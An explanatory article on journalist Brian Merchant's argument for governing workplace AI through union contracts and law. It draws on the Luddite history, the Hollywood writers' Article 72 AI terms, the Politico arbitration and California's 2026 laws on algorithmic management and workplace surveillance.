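# Brian Merchant on governing AI through worker power, union contracts and law

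## What does Merchant want, and why does he start with workers?

Brian Merchant is an American technology journalist who argues that workers should have a say in how employers use artificial intelligence. He thinks the main danger of AI comes from the companies and managers who deploy it, and that the best protection now available is a union contract, with legislation as the other route. He reached this position through the history of the Luddites, the English textile workers of the 1810s who broke machines that employers used to cut wages and standards. His book *Blood in the Machine* (2023) is about them, and he sees the AI boom as a return of their dispute.

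Merchant lives in Los Angeles. Before the Luddite book, he wrote a history of the iPhone and worked as an editor at Motherboard, a technology site. The *Los Angeles Times* then hired him as its technology columnist. Talking Biz News reported that the paper laid him off about a year later, in January 2024. He then became journalist in residence at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group. His newsletter, *Blood in the Machine*, has more than 45,000 subscribers and carries "AI Killed My Job", a series of accounts by workers. The programmer Simon Willison noted in *Copywriters reveal how AI has decimated their industry* (2025) that the series had covered tech workers, translators, artists and copywriters by the end of 2025.

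### What the Luddites asked for

Around 1800, cloth workers were the largest group of workers in England outside farming. Many knitted or wove at home or in small shops, kept their own hours, and knew their machines well enough to modify them. Merchant emphasizes this knowledge of machines in Current Affairs' *Why You Should Be a Luddite* (2024). He argues that people who made their living with machinery objected to what a few owners were doing with it, not to machinery itself.

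The stocking trade around Nottingham is his best case. A good stocking came off the frame as a single tube. Early in the century some hosiers, the merchants who gave out work to the knitters and sold the product, turned to a wider frame that made a flat sheet, from which a worker cut out stockings and sewed them up at the back. The historian Adrian Randall explains in *‘Engines of Mischief’* (2006) that these "cut-ups" angered the knitters because they thought them shoddy and because women and apprentices with little training could make them. Knitters had long used the wide frame to make pantaloons, and nobody had objected. Merchant calls the change deskilling, a modern word for reorganizing a job so that less skilled, lower-paid workers can do it.

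The new methods also broke the rules of the trade. The law required a seven-year apprenticeship, and other rules set the quality of the goods, down to the stitching. Merchant told Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, on the July 2026 podcast episode *A Luddite’s Guide to the AI Economy*, that the early factory owners ignored these rules and told Parliament that times had changed. He compared the owners to Uber, which entered cities by insisting that it was not a taxi company. The knitters believed the law supported them. Randall mentions a royal charter from the reign of Charles II that provided for the destruction of frames that made "spurious articles". The knitters read it as allowing only the tubular stocking.

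Merchant told LAist in *'Blood In The Machine' Connects Hollywood Workers Fight Against AI* that the cloth workers took their complaints to Parliament for ten years. They asked it to enforce the apprenticeship laws, set a minimum wage, and ban paying workers in goods instead of money. Some proposals would also have taxed the machines, or the cloth a machine made beyond what a skilled worker could, and spent part of the revenue on supporting workers. Merchant likens this to a value-added tax, though he gave no source for the tax proposals in the interview. Parliament turned the workers down and then scrapped the old regulations.

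The law banned unions, so the knitters could not use collective bargaining, in which a union and an employer negotiate a binding contract on pay and conditions. Then trade slumped and two harvests failed. In early 1811 knitters in the village of Arnold went into workshops and pulled the jack-wires out of frames that were making cut-ups, which stopped the frames without ruining them. The hosiers would not compromise, and in March a crowd broke fifty frames. Two weeks later the Nottingham hosiers met, condemned the violence, and recommended that the trade pay the old prices for properly made stockings. Randall thinks the agreement held through the summer. This sequence looks much more like a wage negotiation than a revolt against technology. The government eventually sent tens of thousands of troops and made machine-breaking a capital crime. Merchant concludes that factories did not simply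 win in the market, since the state had to use force on their behalf.

However, the Nottingham evidence suits Merchant best. Randall calls resistance to labor-saving technology the one feature common to all the Luddite disturbances, and says the Nottinghamshire men fit that description least well. In Yorkshire the most active Luddites were croppers, who finished woollen cloth by hand, and the shearing frame threatened to do their whole job. One letter signed "Ned Ludd" told a Yorkshire owner to take down his shearing frames by the end of the following week or have at least three hundred men destroy them, and it offered no terms for keeping them. Randall, like Merchant, rejects the popular picture of blind hostility to machines, but "not anti-technology" is too simple a description of the croppers. Even E. P. Thompson, who set out in *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963) to rescue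 these workers from "the enormous condescension of posterity", allowed that their hostility to industrialism may have been backward-looking. The difference between the two trades matters for the lesson Merchant wants to draw, because a knitter could accept the wide frame if prices and quality held, while a cropper had much less to bargain over.

### The same quarrel over AI

Merchant applies the knitters' case to generative AI, the software that produces text, code or images on request. A cheap tool can harm skilled workers even if it can't match them, as long as it is good enough for a manager to get away with using it. In 2025 he told Charter, a publication about work, that bosses more often use automation to "break down tasks" and "deskill labor", or as "leverage against workers", than to replace anyone outright.

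Translation shows how the deskilling works. A company runs a document through a machine and then pays a person to correct the result. Correcting it still takes a translator's knowledge, but the company can call the work editing and pay less for it. Merchant's other example is Klarna, a payments company that announced it was replacing 700 call-center workers with AI. Months later its chief executive said the emphasis on cost had lowered quality, and the company began a pilot that brought back human customer support using gig workers. Illustrators told Merchant they were losing work that nobody outside a company sees, such as art for presentations and internal magazines, where a picture 60 or 70 percent as good will do.

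Using AI as leverage requires even less of the technology, because an employer who has automated nothing can still suggest that AI might do the work. Staff who believe this will think twice before they ask for a raise or try to organize. This is why Merchant repeated to Current Affairs the line that "a robot is not coming for your job, management is." If the harm comes from a manager's decision, other people can contest that decision, and the important question is who gets to take part in it.

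Merchant's evidence is mostly testimony. He has heard from hundreds of workers, but he invited people affected by AI to write to him, and he grants that the sample is somewhat self-selecting. The accounts show how deskilling happens but are weak evidence of how common it is. His argument has the advantage of not depending on AI doing the work badly, a question on which he keeps an open mind. But it becomes harder to apply as the models improve. If a tool can do a whole job as well as the person did, that person is in the cropper's position, where having a say over the terms helps less.

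### The middle road

Bateman suggested to Merchant that some ways of organizing work may be too productive to resist. He could imagine regulators having kept Uber out, but not really a world in which people still made cloth in cottages, and he wondered whether society can do more in such cases than reduce the harm. Merchant answered that there is a middle course between refusing a technology and letting employers impose it, but only if workers have real power over the conditions in which it is introduced. In 1810, that might have meant putting the new machines in worker-controlled workshops. Merchant accepted that England might then have produced less cloth.

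Merchant's modest first step is to raise union density, the share of employees who belong to a union. His reason, he told Charter, is that an employer's goodwill does not last. A company may sincerely introduce AI to help its staff, then later cut some of them and tell the rest to use AI to do the work of those it cut. Only a contract or a law still binds the company after its plans change. He thinks contracts are the best means workers have now, and he cites several existing ones as models.

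Union contracts cover few American workers, and Merchant says himself that this limits who can benefit. According to White (2026), in *From Industrial Sedition to Industrial Democracy to the End of Unionism*, more than 30 percent of non-farm workers in the United States belonged to unions in the 1940s and 1950s. The share is now below 10 percent, and around 6 percent in private companies. Union membership has fallen from a peak of 21 million in the late 1970s to about 14 million, even though the workforce has grown much larger. Merchant's reporting finds that illustrators and copywriters are among the people worst hit, and many of them freelance. American labor law gives independent contractors no right to bargain collectively, so higher union membership would do little for them unless the law changed.

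Merchant's program is vague beyond the first step. In *The AI Boom Is a Corporate Project. It Can Be Disrupted*, an interview from the same summer, Kelly Hayes asked him what winning would mean. He replied that people must keep opposing the AI companies now, including at city halls where residents fight new data centers. Society, he said, must then work out democratic ways to develop and deploy technology, and after that ensure that everyone shares in what it produces. For the last two steps, he mostly pointed to other people's ideas, such as the economic writer Aaron Benanav's proposals for cooperatives or councils that would debate which technologies to build. He also wondered about confining generative AI to something like a public university, and said he did not have the answers. He admitted to Bateman that he ought to spend more time writing a political manifesto. He recommended Miriam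 Cherry's *The Future Encyclopedia of Luddism*, a piece of speculative fiction which imagines that the Luddites had won, for a picture of the middle road.

Merchant is a journalist and hasn't published a manifesto, so it is unclear what he means by "democratic control." It could mean that employers must warn staff before introducing a system, that staff may veto the system, or that staff own the firm. Merchant has spoken warmly of all three at different times. They would require very different concessions from employers, and someone could easily support advance notice while rejecting worker ownership. His near-term requests are at the mild end of this range. His host, the AI Now Institute, has a more detailed agenda, and its 2025 road map also calls for worker organizing, but the road map states the institute's position, not necessarily his.

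### Consumers and China

Bateman's first objection was that Merchant describes a fight between workers and bosses when much of it is between workers and consumers. He had worked with professional interpreters and admired them, but they are expensive and hard to schedule, and they tire so quickly that a client sometimes has to hire two. He would be delighted to have a really good live translation device.

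Merchant agreed with part of this. He was using Google Translate in France at the time, and he had enjoyed being able to read the ordering machines in Japanese restaurants. Nobody hires an interpreter for a week's holiday, he said, so here AI creates a market without taking anyone's work. The problem arises when AI enters a market where people already earn a living, and he said he had no answer for that case. He added that investors' money distorts the comparison. Uber could lose money for years, squeeze out its competitors and then raise its prices, and AI companies have far more to spend.

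The distinction between new and existing markets is sensible but of limited use, because the software that reads menus for a new market will also read contracts in an existing one. The point about subsidies is better. If AI firms are selling below cost, we can't infer much from today's low prices about what consumers will gain in the long run. That argument would no longer hold if the services stayed cheap after the subsidies ended.

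Bateman then gave the example of his neighborhood's cooperative grocery, which is owned by its shoppers, pays a living wage and seems never to lose an employee. He loves it, but he had just told his wife that they could not afford to go there so often, and he increasingly shops at an ordinary supermarket that he finds grim. He asked whether Merchant's whole economy would work like the cooperative. Merchant thought the shop was an extreme case, serving a niche with the most organic goods it could find. He also said that people are awash in cheap junk and would happily vote for less of it. He may be right about junk, but Bateman's objection about affordability stands for groceries, because telling a household on a tight budget that the cheaper product is worse does not help it.

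Merchant gave a better example when discussing a different question. He told Bateman that American car plants sixty or seventy years ago had heavily automated assembly lines, and workers could still buy houses and retire on good pensions. If that is the model, a union accepts automation and bargains over its share of the gains, and the buyer need not lose much. This program is more reassuring than the one the cooperative suggests, and it would require less of employers than worker control.

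Bateman's other objection was that if the United States restrains AI, China may not, and could then pull ahead in industry and in war. Merchant called this argument more than 90 percent specious, a story that AI companies tell to escape regulation or win government contracts. Bateman granted that the companies have their motives and asked about the other 10 percent. Merchant said it did not worry him. He said China already runs a harsh surveillance state, and he did not see what it would do with better AI that was worse than what the United States was already doing. He cited the American military's use of AI in Venezuela and Iran, and the Israeli army's use of it to select targets. He argued that such systems can be deadly without being accurate, because they speed up decisions and let the people making those decisions feel less responsible.

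This is a serious argument about how governments use AI in war, but it does not answer Bateman's point about relative power. Even if both countries handled the technology badly, it might still matter a great deal which had the stronger economy and army.

Merchant's program is modest, which protects it from this objection. A contract that requires a newspaper to consult its reporters before installing a chatbot does nothing to slow the training of a more powerful model, and it has no obvious bearing on the military balance. The objection is stronger if such contracts spread widely enough to hold back productivity across whole industries. It is strongest against the campaigns to stop data centers, which Merchant also supports. He told Hayes that at one point about 30 percent of the projects that met sustained opposition had been canceled. Those campaigns target the computing capacity that Bateman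 was worried about, so to defend them Merchant would need a reply to the remaining 10 percent.

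## How do union contracts limit AI, and have they worked?

In May 2023 the Writers Guild of America (WGA), the union for American film and television writers, went on strike against the Hollywood studios. About 11,500 writers struck for 148 days. They wanted limits on AI, minimum staff numbers and more money from streaming. The studios at first refused to bargain over AI, according to the writer John Rogers in *Guild Stays on Top of AI Developments*, an article in the guild's magazine, Written By. When the strike ended that September, Merchant concluded that the humans had won. The settlement is the first of his two main examples of a contract that restrains AI. The second, at the news company Politico, covers far fewer people but has been tested harder.

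### What the writers won

The AI terms form Article 72 of the guild's contract with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which bargains for the studios. *What the 2023 Hollywood Writers’ Agreement Says About the Use of AI* (2023) reproduces the article in full. Under the article's opening definition, AI is not a person, so it cannot be a "writer", and the text it produces is not "literary material", the contract's term for the writing that studios must pay for and credit.

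A studio that gives a writer AI-generated text must disclose where it came from. When the guild decides who gets credit, that text cannot count as source material, as a novel adapted into a film would. The studio may not make a writer use a program such as ChatGPT to write, although it can require one that checks for plagiarism. A writer who wants to use AI needs the studio's consent, and the result counts as the writer's own work. The two sides reached no agreement on training AI on members' scripts, but the guild reserved the right to argue that it breaks the contract or the law.

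Article 72 controls what a studio owes the people it hires to work on AI-generated screenplays. It doesn't limit how many of those screenplays the studio can generate, and Vice pointed out as the strike ended that studios could still use AI. The guild's summary, that "AI can't write or rewrite literary material", makes the clause sound like a ban.

If a studio now uses AI to generate a screenplay for a film with a budget of at least $5 million, then hires a writer to rewrite it, the studio must pay the writer at least $126,899. That is the same as the minimum for an original screenplay in the WGA's *Schedule of Minimums* (2026). Article 72 gives a nearly identical example, in which the studio owes the minimum for a full screenplay, $103,822, plus the $23,077 that a writer receives for starting with no assigned material. If an AI draft counted as a script, the studio could pay only the minimum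 for a rewrite, which is $46,152 according to AMPTP's *2026 WGA Basic Agreement Wage Rate Tables* (2026). Since May 2026, a "page-one rewrite", which replaces nearly all of an existing script, has had a higher minimum of $57,500, but even that is less than half of what the studio owes when the existing script came from AI.

Article 72 also protects the writer's credit by keeping the AI draft from counting as source material. If it did count, the writer would appear to be adapting an existing story and could lose separated rights, a set of benefits for the author of original material that includes payments for sequels. If the studio then brings in a second writer, that person gets the ordinary rewrite fee, and the first writer's script counts as the earlier work. Credit is worth money because a film's credited writers share 1.2 percent of the distributor's receipts when it goes to television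 or streaming.

A studio that starts from an AI draft must still pay the first writer the full minimum fee, which is close to the bargain the Nottingham knitters wanted.

These terms partly address the complaint that unions hold back a useful tool, because a writer who finds AI helpful may use it with the studio's consent and keep the full fee. Rogers told LAist that every writer he knew loathed AI, but that the guild wanted to leave room for future uses such as research. But if AI drafts one day need only light corrections, a studio will still owe a full screenplay fee for an afternoon's work, and it will have a strong reason to try to do without the writer.

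### Have the studios complied?

Article 72 lets the guild meet each studio at least twice a year, under confidentiality agreements, to discuss the studio's use of AI. By 2025 the guild had met every major studio. *Written By* reported that it had seen no evidence of studios generating scripts or giving writers AI material to work on.

This is encouraging, but it is hard to know how much of it is due to the contract. The studios had their own reason for caution, because American copyright law requires a human author and studios want to own their scripts. The contract lets a studio refuse a writer's use of AI on copyright grounds. The guild also learns of breaches mainly from the studios' disclosures or from writers who notice something, so the terms seem to rely on the studios' good faith.

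The guild does rely on the studios' goodwill to detect breaches. A studio could have an employee retype an AI draft and present it as human work, and the next writer might never know. The pay rule also has a gap. It covers only AI text that nobody has published or otherwise exploited, so a studio could release a generated story as an e-book and then assign it as source material. The contract forbids publishing AI text to evade the rule, but the guild would have to prove that intent. Once the guild has evidence of a breach, however, it no longer needs the studio's goodwill, because it can file a grievance, take the case to an arbitrator and demand relevant information under federal labor law.

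A more serious limit is that Article 72 sets the price of a writer's work without requiring a studio to hire a writer. Television has a separate rule requiring many series to employ at least two writers during production in addition to the showrunner. But a film studio that could shoot an AI script without any rewriting would owe nobody a fee under Article 72. The WGA says in its summary of the 2026 contract that the industry's contraction has already reduced the number of jobs. It does not blame AI, but high minimum fees are little help to a writer with no work. Merchant's verdict was right about the terms that the writers won in 2023, but it is less secure as a prediction about their jobs.

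Training data has caused more open conflict. The studios own the copyright in most scripts, so the guild needs them to challenge the AI companies. In December 2024 the guild wrote to the heads of seven companies, including Disney, Netflix and Warner Bros. Discovery, and it has urged the studios to "come off the sidelines". WGA East's *Artificial Intelligence* also lists a November 2025 court brief in a case between Reuters and Ross Intelligence. In the brief, the writers' unions and other groups defended a ruling that training AI on copyrighted material without consent was not fair use, the exception to copyright that permits some copying.

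### The 2026 contract

The guild's next chance to improve the terms came in the spring of 2026. Fortune (2026) described a surprise agreement after only weeks of talks. The WGA (2026) announced that April that members had approved it by 4,282 votes to 456.

The new contract keeps all the AI protections from 2023 and adds one. Under the memorandum that the WGA (2026) signed with the studios, a studio must notify the guild in writing if it sells an outside company a license to train a commercial, public-facing AI system on members' scripts. The guild can then ask for a meeting about the license, "including remuneration, if any". Writers therefore have no guaranteed share of the money and cannot stop the sale. A studio does not have to notify the guild if it trains its own model or licenses scripts to an affiliated company, and several of the studios belong to groups that could do either.

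The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* found the guild's summary "fairly light" on AI. The guild had put its health fund first. The fund should receive at least $321 million in extra contributions over the life of the contract, including $280 million in new money from the companies. That may well have been a sensible choice for the members, but it shows a weakness in relying on contracts to govern AI, because a union has limited leverage and must use some of it on health insurance. The contract also runs for four years instead of the usual three, so the AI terms will probably stay the same until May 2030, even if the technology changes a lot.

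### The Politico case

Politico broke the AI terms of its contract with the PEN Guild, and the union proved it. The guild, which represents journalists at Politico and its sister publication E&E News, formed in 2021 and ratified its first contract in 2024. The contract requires the company to give 60 days' notice and bargain in good faith before it introduces an AI tool that would materially affect the journalists' duties or could lead to layoffs. Any AI the company uses in newsgathering must also meet Politico's ethical standards and have human oversight.

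Management launched two products without doing this, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025), a statement from the PEN Guild's parent union. The first, Live Summaries, put AI-written coverage of the 2024 Democratic convention and the vice-presidential debate at the top of the homepage. No editor checked it, and Politico left factual errors uncorrected. The second, Capitol AI Report-Builder, let paying subscribers generate 500-word policy reports that cited the journalists' articles and sometimes badly misrepresented them. No editor reviewed these reports either.

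An arbitrator, a private judge who rules on disputes under the contract, decided the case. When Merchant discussed it with Bateman in July 2026, he said it had gone to the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces labor law. He had described it correctly in his newsletter Blood in the Machine, in *Journalists win a key battle over AI in the newsroom*, so the remark was probably a slip. It undersells his argument, because the president appoints the board's members and its policies tend to change with the administration, whereas the arbitrator only had to decide whether Politico had kept a promise in the contract it had signed.

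The arbitrator ruled on November 26, 2025, that it had not. The union had filed its first grievances in August 2024, and the hearing took place in July 2025, as Roush (2025) reported in *Politico/E&E News reporters go to arbitration over AI*. In a message published by Press Gazette, management told staff that it respected the decision but that Politico did not plan on "being left behind". After months of negotiation over a remedy, the company agreed in May 2026 to close the Report-Builder and never to bring back Live Summaries, as the union announced in NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools*.

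The Politico case is the best evidence for Merchant's view that a contract can bind an employer after its plans change. The journalists got both products withdrawn, although the contract gave them only a right to notice and bargaining. If Politico had warned the union, negotiated, and had editors check the text, it could probably have launched both tools. Readers would then have seen fewer mistakes, and the contract would have delayed the tools by about two months, or somewhat longer if the talks dragged on, which seems a small burden for a newsroom.

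But the process took 21 months from the first grievance to the remedy, and by then the election that Live Summaries had covered was long over. A company that expects a new product to earn its money quickly might launch it anyway and contest any grievance afterward.

Part of the ruling may also weaken as AI improves. The arbitrator wrote that AI, "as used in these instances, cannot yet rival" human work for accuracy and reliability, and a better model could remove that complaint. It would not affect the finding on notice and bargaining, because Politico owed the journalists both however good the software was. A union that wants its AI clause to last should therefore rely more on the duty to bargain than on the claim that machines make mistakes.

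### Most workers have no contract

The PEN Guild represented a little over 225 journalists when it won its remedy. Most American workers have nothing like its contract. Unions represented only 11.2 percent of employees in 2025, including 1.8 million people who were covered by a union contract but didn't belong to the union, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union Members Summary* (2026).

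Union coverage is lowest in much of the office work that AI can do. The membership rate is 0.8 percent in finance, 1.2 percent in insurance, and 1.3 percent in professional and technical services, a category that includes law, accounting, software and advertising. In utilities it is 17.8 percent. These figures fit a 2024 finding by Brookings Institution researchers that the jobs most exposed to generative AI are among the least unionized.

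Merchant's answer is to organize more workplaces, and he told Bateman that the first step is for more workers to learn that such contracts exist. The trend is very slightly in his favor. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank with close ties to labor, calculated in *Union membership rose in 2025* that unions represented 463,000 more workers that year than in 2024. The share of workers they represented rose only from 11.1 to 11.2 percent. At that pace, unions would need almost ninety years to represent 20 percent of workers, about the share who belonged to one in 1983. Helping copywriters who are losing work now probably requires a faster approach, such as changing the law.

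The Economic Policy Institute supports the Protecting the Right to Organize Act, a bill that the House of Representatives passed in 2020 and 2021 but the Senate did not. Employers who illegally retaliate against organizers would face fines. If a new union and an employer could not agree on a first contract, they would go to mediation and then to binding arbitration. This could shorten the wait for unions like the PEN Guild, which took about three years from its founding to reach a first contract. The bill would also widen the definition of an employee for bargaining purposes. An illustrator who regularly works for an advertising agency might gain the right to bargain, because illustration is part of the agency's ordinary business, but one who draws for a bank's internal magazine probably would not.

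A further obstacle is that American unions usually bargain with one employer at a time. In a 2015 paper for the Roosevelt Institute, another progressive think tank, the law professor Mark Barenberg proposed legal changes that would make it easier to organize, bargain and strike across several employers. He was writing before the AI boom, but the difference between Merchant's two examples supports his point. The writers' contract binds hundreds of production companies, so writers keep the same minimum fees when they move between them, and none of those companies can undercut the others by paying less for rewriting AI drafts. The PEN Guild's contract binds one publisher, whose non-union competitors can launch the same tools without telling anyone.

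The bill the Economic Policy Institute supports would mainly help workers win more contracts like Politico's. Barenberg's approach would do more for people who move from job to job, as many workers in Merchant's reporting do, but it would require a bigger change in how American employers and unions deal with each other.

A union that wins recognition still has to negotiate terms on AI into its contract. Federal law requires employers to bargain over pay and working conditions, but not over every business decision. In *First National Maintenance v. NLRB* (1981), the Supreme Court held that an employer does not have to bargain over a decision to close part of its business for economic reasons. The Court expressly left open whether employers must bargain over automation. A clause like the PEN Guild's removes much of that doubt, because the employer has already agreed to bargain.

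## Which laws on workplace surveillance and automation does he support?

Merchant also supports legislation, which can protect the large majority of workers who have no union contract. He has followed California's bills most closely, because the state's economy is so big that companies often apply its rules in other markets. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed several of the unions' AI bills in 2025, but in 2026 he signed most of what they asked for.

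### The bill Newsom vetoed

The best-known bill of 2025 was Senate Bill 7, nicknamed the "No Robo Bosses Act". It covered automated decision systems, meaning software that makes or shapes decisions about workers, such as by scoring their performance or planning their shifts. The bill would have barred employers from relying on such a system alone to discipline or fire anyone. It would also have stopped them from using the software to punish workers for unionizing or to infer their religion, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025).

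The bill's most demanding requirement was advance notice. Employers would have had to tell workers at least 30 days before introducing a system that affected their pay, hours, tasks, promotion or almost any other condition of work, according to the employment lawyers Karasik, Johnsrud and Schaller in *Robo Boss Rejection*. Employers would have had to give a second notice when they disciplined or fired a worker mainly because of the software. The penalty would have been $500 per violation. Only the state's labor commissioner and public prosecutors could have enforced the bill, which gave workers no right to sue.

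While Governor Gavin Newsom was deciding whether to sign SB 7 and other bills, Merchant published a post called *We're about to find out if Silicon Valley owns Gavin Newsom*. He thought the bills could restrain some of the AI industry's "worst impulses" and presented Newsom's decision as a test of the industry's lobbying.

Newsom vetoed SB 7 on October 13, 2025. He complained that it "imposes unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools", as quoted by HR Dive. He also said that it did not directly address misuse, that it might take away a useful way of rewarding good employees, and that the state's privacy agency was about to issue partly overlapping rules. Merchant later wrote in *Silicon Valley's capture of our political institutions is all but complete* that Newsom had, with two exceptions, signed the "toothless" bills and vetoed the ones the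 industry disliked.

Newsom had a point about the notices. Karasik and colleagues list scheduling platforms and AI-based training programs among the tools SB 7 covered, so a café that planned shifts with an app might have had to send every employee a formal notice about it.

### The bill he signed

State Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 7, tried again in 2026 with SB 947. He dropped the advance notice and also the protections for gig workers, which Uber and Lyft had opposed, as Maxwell reported in *Newsom Sticks It to Trump, Signs ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* (2026). The successive drafts in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that legislators then removed workers' right to sue for damages and their right to a copy of the last 12 months of their own data. The final version entitles workers only to a description of the data.

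Newsom signed SB 947 on September 30, 2026, and it takes effect on July 1, 2027. *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) reports that union leaders had told him his decisions on their AI bills would affect their support if he ran for president. This probably helps explain why he was more receptive than the year before. It also shows that unions can have more leverage over a governor than they have in most workplaces, since they won a rule that protects employees who have never joined a union.

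The law applies to public and private employers of any size. Its text, in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), exempts software that an employer needs to comply with federal rules or contracts on aircraft, defense or space. A union can waive the law in its contract only if the contract contains its own protection from "algorithmic management", or supervision by software.

### An example from a warehouse

Suppose a warehouse uses software to count how many packages each worker scans per hour. The software flags one worker for dismissal because her rate has been low for three weeks. Her rate is low because a conveyor near her station keeps jamming, which the software does not record.

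SB 7 would have required the company to tell its staff about the software a month before it started using it. The company could not have fired her based on the flag alone, and if the flag was the main reason, it would have had to tell her so.

Under SB 947, the company can introduce the software without telling anyone, but it cannot fire her because of the flag alone. If it relies "primarily" on the flag, it must have a person corroborate the decision, and it must drop the flag if that person cannot corroborate it or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. If the company then fires her, it must tell her in writing at the time that it relied primarily on software and that a human reviewed the result. The notice must also name someone she can contact, and she can then ask for a description of the data about her.

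The human check could be superficial. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) tells employers that the reviewer will need to look at evaluations, personnel files and witness interviews. But the law makes these optional and also lets the reviewer use the same data that produced the flag. A manager could open the scan log, confirm that the worker's rate was low and approve the dismissal without hearing about the conveyor. A manager who knew about the conveyor and found the flag misleading would have to disregard the flag, but the law doesn't require anyone to ask the worker.

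The law also doesn't define "primarily". The company could say that the flag was one of several reasons, in which case it would owe her neither the check nor the notice. The law does limit this defense. Once her side shows that the company used software to make the decision, the company must prove that it did not rely primarily on the software or that it followed the rules. But that clause refers to a "disciplinary or deactivation decision", while the rest of the law says "disciplinary or termination". The wording looks like a leftover from the draft that covered gig workers, and an employer might argue that the clause does not apply to firings.

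If the company breaks the rules, she can complain to the labor commissioner, and the penalty is again $500 per violation. The commissioner or a prosecutor can also go to court and seek punitive damages. The law itself gives her no right to sue.

A worker who is dismissed mainly loses the early warning under SB 947, compared with SB 7. She loses more if the software never recommends firing her but cuts her hours or gives her the worst shifts. SB 7 would have required notice of such a system, while SB 947 does not require the company to tell her anything about it. The company still may not use the software to break other employment or civil rights laws.

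### Did the changes answer the employers?

The new version largely resolves the complaint that the earlier one was too broad. The café with the scheduling app does not have to send a notice, and a company can use software to decide who gets a bonus, one of the uses Newsom had wanted to protect.

SB 947 only partly addresses the complaint about duplication. An employer that gives the notice it requires does not have to give a very similar one under another state law. But businesses covered by California's privacy act must still follow the privacy agency's rules, which Newsom mentioned in his veto. CDF Labor Law adds that the state's Civil Rights Council has had anti-discrimination rules for these systems since October 2025.

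The California Chamber of Commerce opposed SB 947 over the cost of compliance and the potential penalties, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). The penalty did not change, though far fewer decisions can now lead to one. The Chamber's objection seems the weakest, since a company about to fire someone can usually afford to have a manager check the reason.

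These changes made the bill acceptable to Newsom but removed the parts most useful for Merchant's purposes. Workers can hardly have a say over a technology if they first hear about it when they lose their jobs. The Politico journalists won their case because their contract promised them a say beforehand.

### Bathrooms and emotions

Newsom signed two narrower surveillance laws on the same day. AB 1331 bars employers from using any surveillance tool, with or without AI, to monitor employees in workplace bathrooms. Under the text in GovBuddy's *AB 1331* (2026), employees may also leave tracking devices outside, unless state or federal law requires them to stay available during breaks. Employers may still check a device for an employee's entry and exit and require a badge or personal alarm that records no sound or video and contains no AI. An earlier version, described in the California Senate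 Judiciary Committee's *AB 1331 (Elhawary)*, also covered locker rooms, changing areas, breakrooms, lactation spaces and cafeterias.

AB 1883 bans AI tools that infer an employee's emotional state or collect neural data (measurements of nervous system activity). GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026) shows that the law allows employers to use surveillance tools "to ensure safety", which could become a large exception if employers claim to be watching for tired or angry staff. Johnson spoke to Nicolle Pillion, who answers patients' calls for the health company Kaiser Permanente. Software scores her empathy, and she has struggled with it because her voice is hoarse. The law seems to be aimed at tools like this, but an employer could argue that the software rates how a worker sounds to patients and doesn't infer what she feels.

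Both laws carry penalties of up to $500 per violation, and the labor commissioner and public prosecutors enforce them. Like SB 947, both have an exemption for federal aircraft and defense work. Neither specifies a start date, so both take effect on January 1, 2027.

### Laws against replacing workers

The laws described so far govern how employers use AI on their workers. Only a few of California's new laws restrict employers from replacing workers with AI, and these mostly cover health care and public education.

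AB 1979 bars hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices from letting AI independently perform any clinical task that the law reserves for licensed professionals. They also may not use AI to direct unlicensed staff in such a task. According to GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026), they must take reasonable steps to ensure that clinicians can exercise their own judgment when AI informs a patient's care. Reminders and routine documentation are exempt. The professional licensing boards can enforce the law. Newsom signed it with the September package, and under California's usual timetable it takes effect in January 2027.

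Newsom had already signed two education laws. AB 2148, from June 30, defines a public school employee or contractor as a "natural person". It began as a much broader bill that would have stopped schools from requiring staff to use educational technology, as EdSource reported in *California law ensures humans, not AI, are teaching K-12 students* (2026). SB 928, from August 27, requires California State University faculty, defined to include librarians, counselors and coaches, to be people. Neither law has a penalty of its own.

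Merchant describes these education laws as preventing bosses from replacing workers with AI "outright". The word "outright" matters because SB 928 expressly allows university employees to use AI tools, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 928* (2026). A university could still employ only human lecturers but halve their number by doubling class sizes and using AI to grade papers and answer students' questions.

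SB 951, another of the September laws, requires private employers to include information about AI in the notice they must already give before a mass layoff, if AI wholly or substantially caused the job losses. It does not prevent the layoffs. The law also requires the state's employment department to study AI's effect on hiring and the workforce. This could eventually provide better evidence than the accounts workers volunteer to Merchant.

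He also counts a new tax credit for local news as an AI labor law. A publisher gets $20,000 a year for each of its first five full-time reporters and $15,000 for each one after that. If it replaces a reporter with software, it loses the credit. This may be a better model for the illustrators and copywriters in Merchant's reporting, who have no license to protect their work, but the state would have to pay for every job it wants to keep.

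### What Merchant wants from an AI law

The day after the September signing, Merchant published *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US* (2026). He admitted that they were also some of the only ones, that some were narrow, and that legislators had scaled others down to get them passed. Still, he called the package "a real victory for labor". A year earlier he had been too gloomy, describing the industry's political power as "all but insurmountable", at least for the time being.

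In the same post, Annette Bernhardt, who directs the technology and work program at the UC Berkeley Labor Center, called it "a breakthrough moment in tech policy". She said that employers' use of monitoring and management software had "literally no rules of the road", and that much remained to be done. Saying there were no rules is a slight exaggeration, because the Civil Rights Council has some, but they concern discrimination and would not help the warehouse worker with the broken conveyor.

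Unions won seven of the nine AI bills they pushed for, by Johnson's count. Merchant regretted that Newsom vetoed a bill protecting nurses who challenge unsafe uses of AI. Newsom also vetoed a bill that would have made public employers give unions 45 days' notice before buying or introducing AI that affects their members. SB 238, a workplace surveillance bill, stalled in an Assembly committee. LegiScan's *CA SB238* (2026) records that the bill's author canceled a hearing in July.

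Merchant's reactions to bills suggest some criteria for a good AI law, though he hasn't published any. In 2025 he judged bills largely by whether the tech industry opposed them. Industry opposition is a reasonable clue that a bill would change something, but companies also oppose badly written bills.

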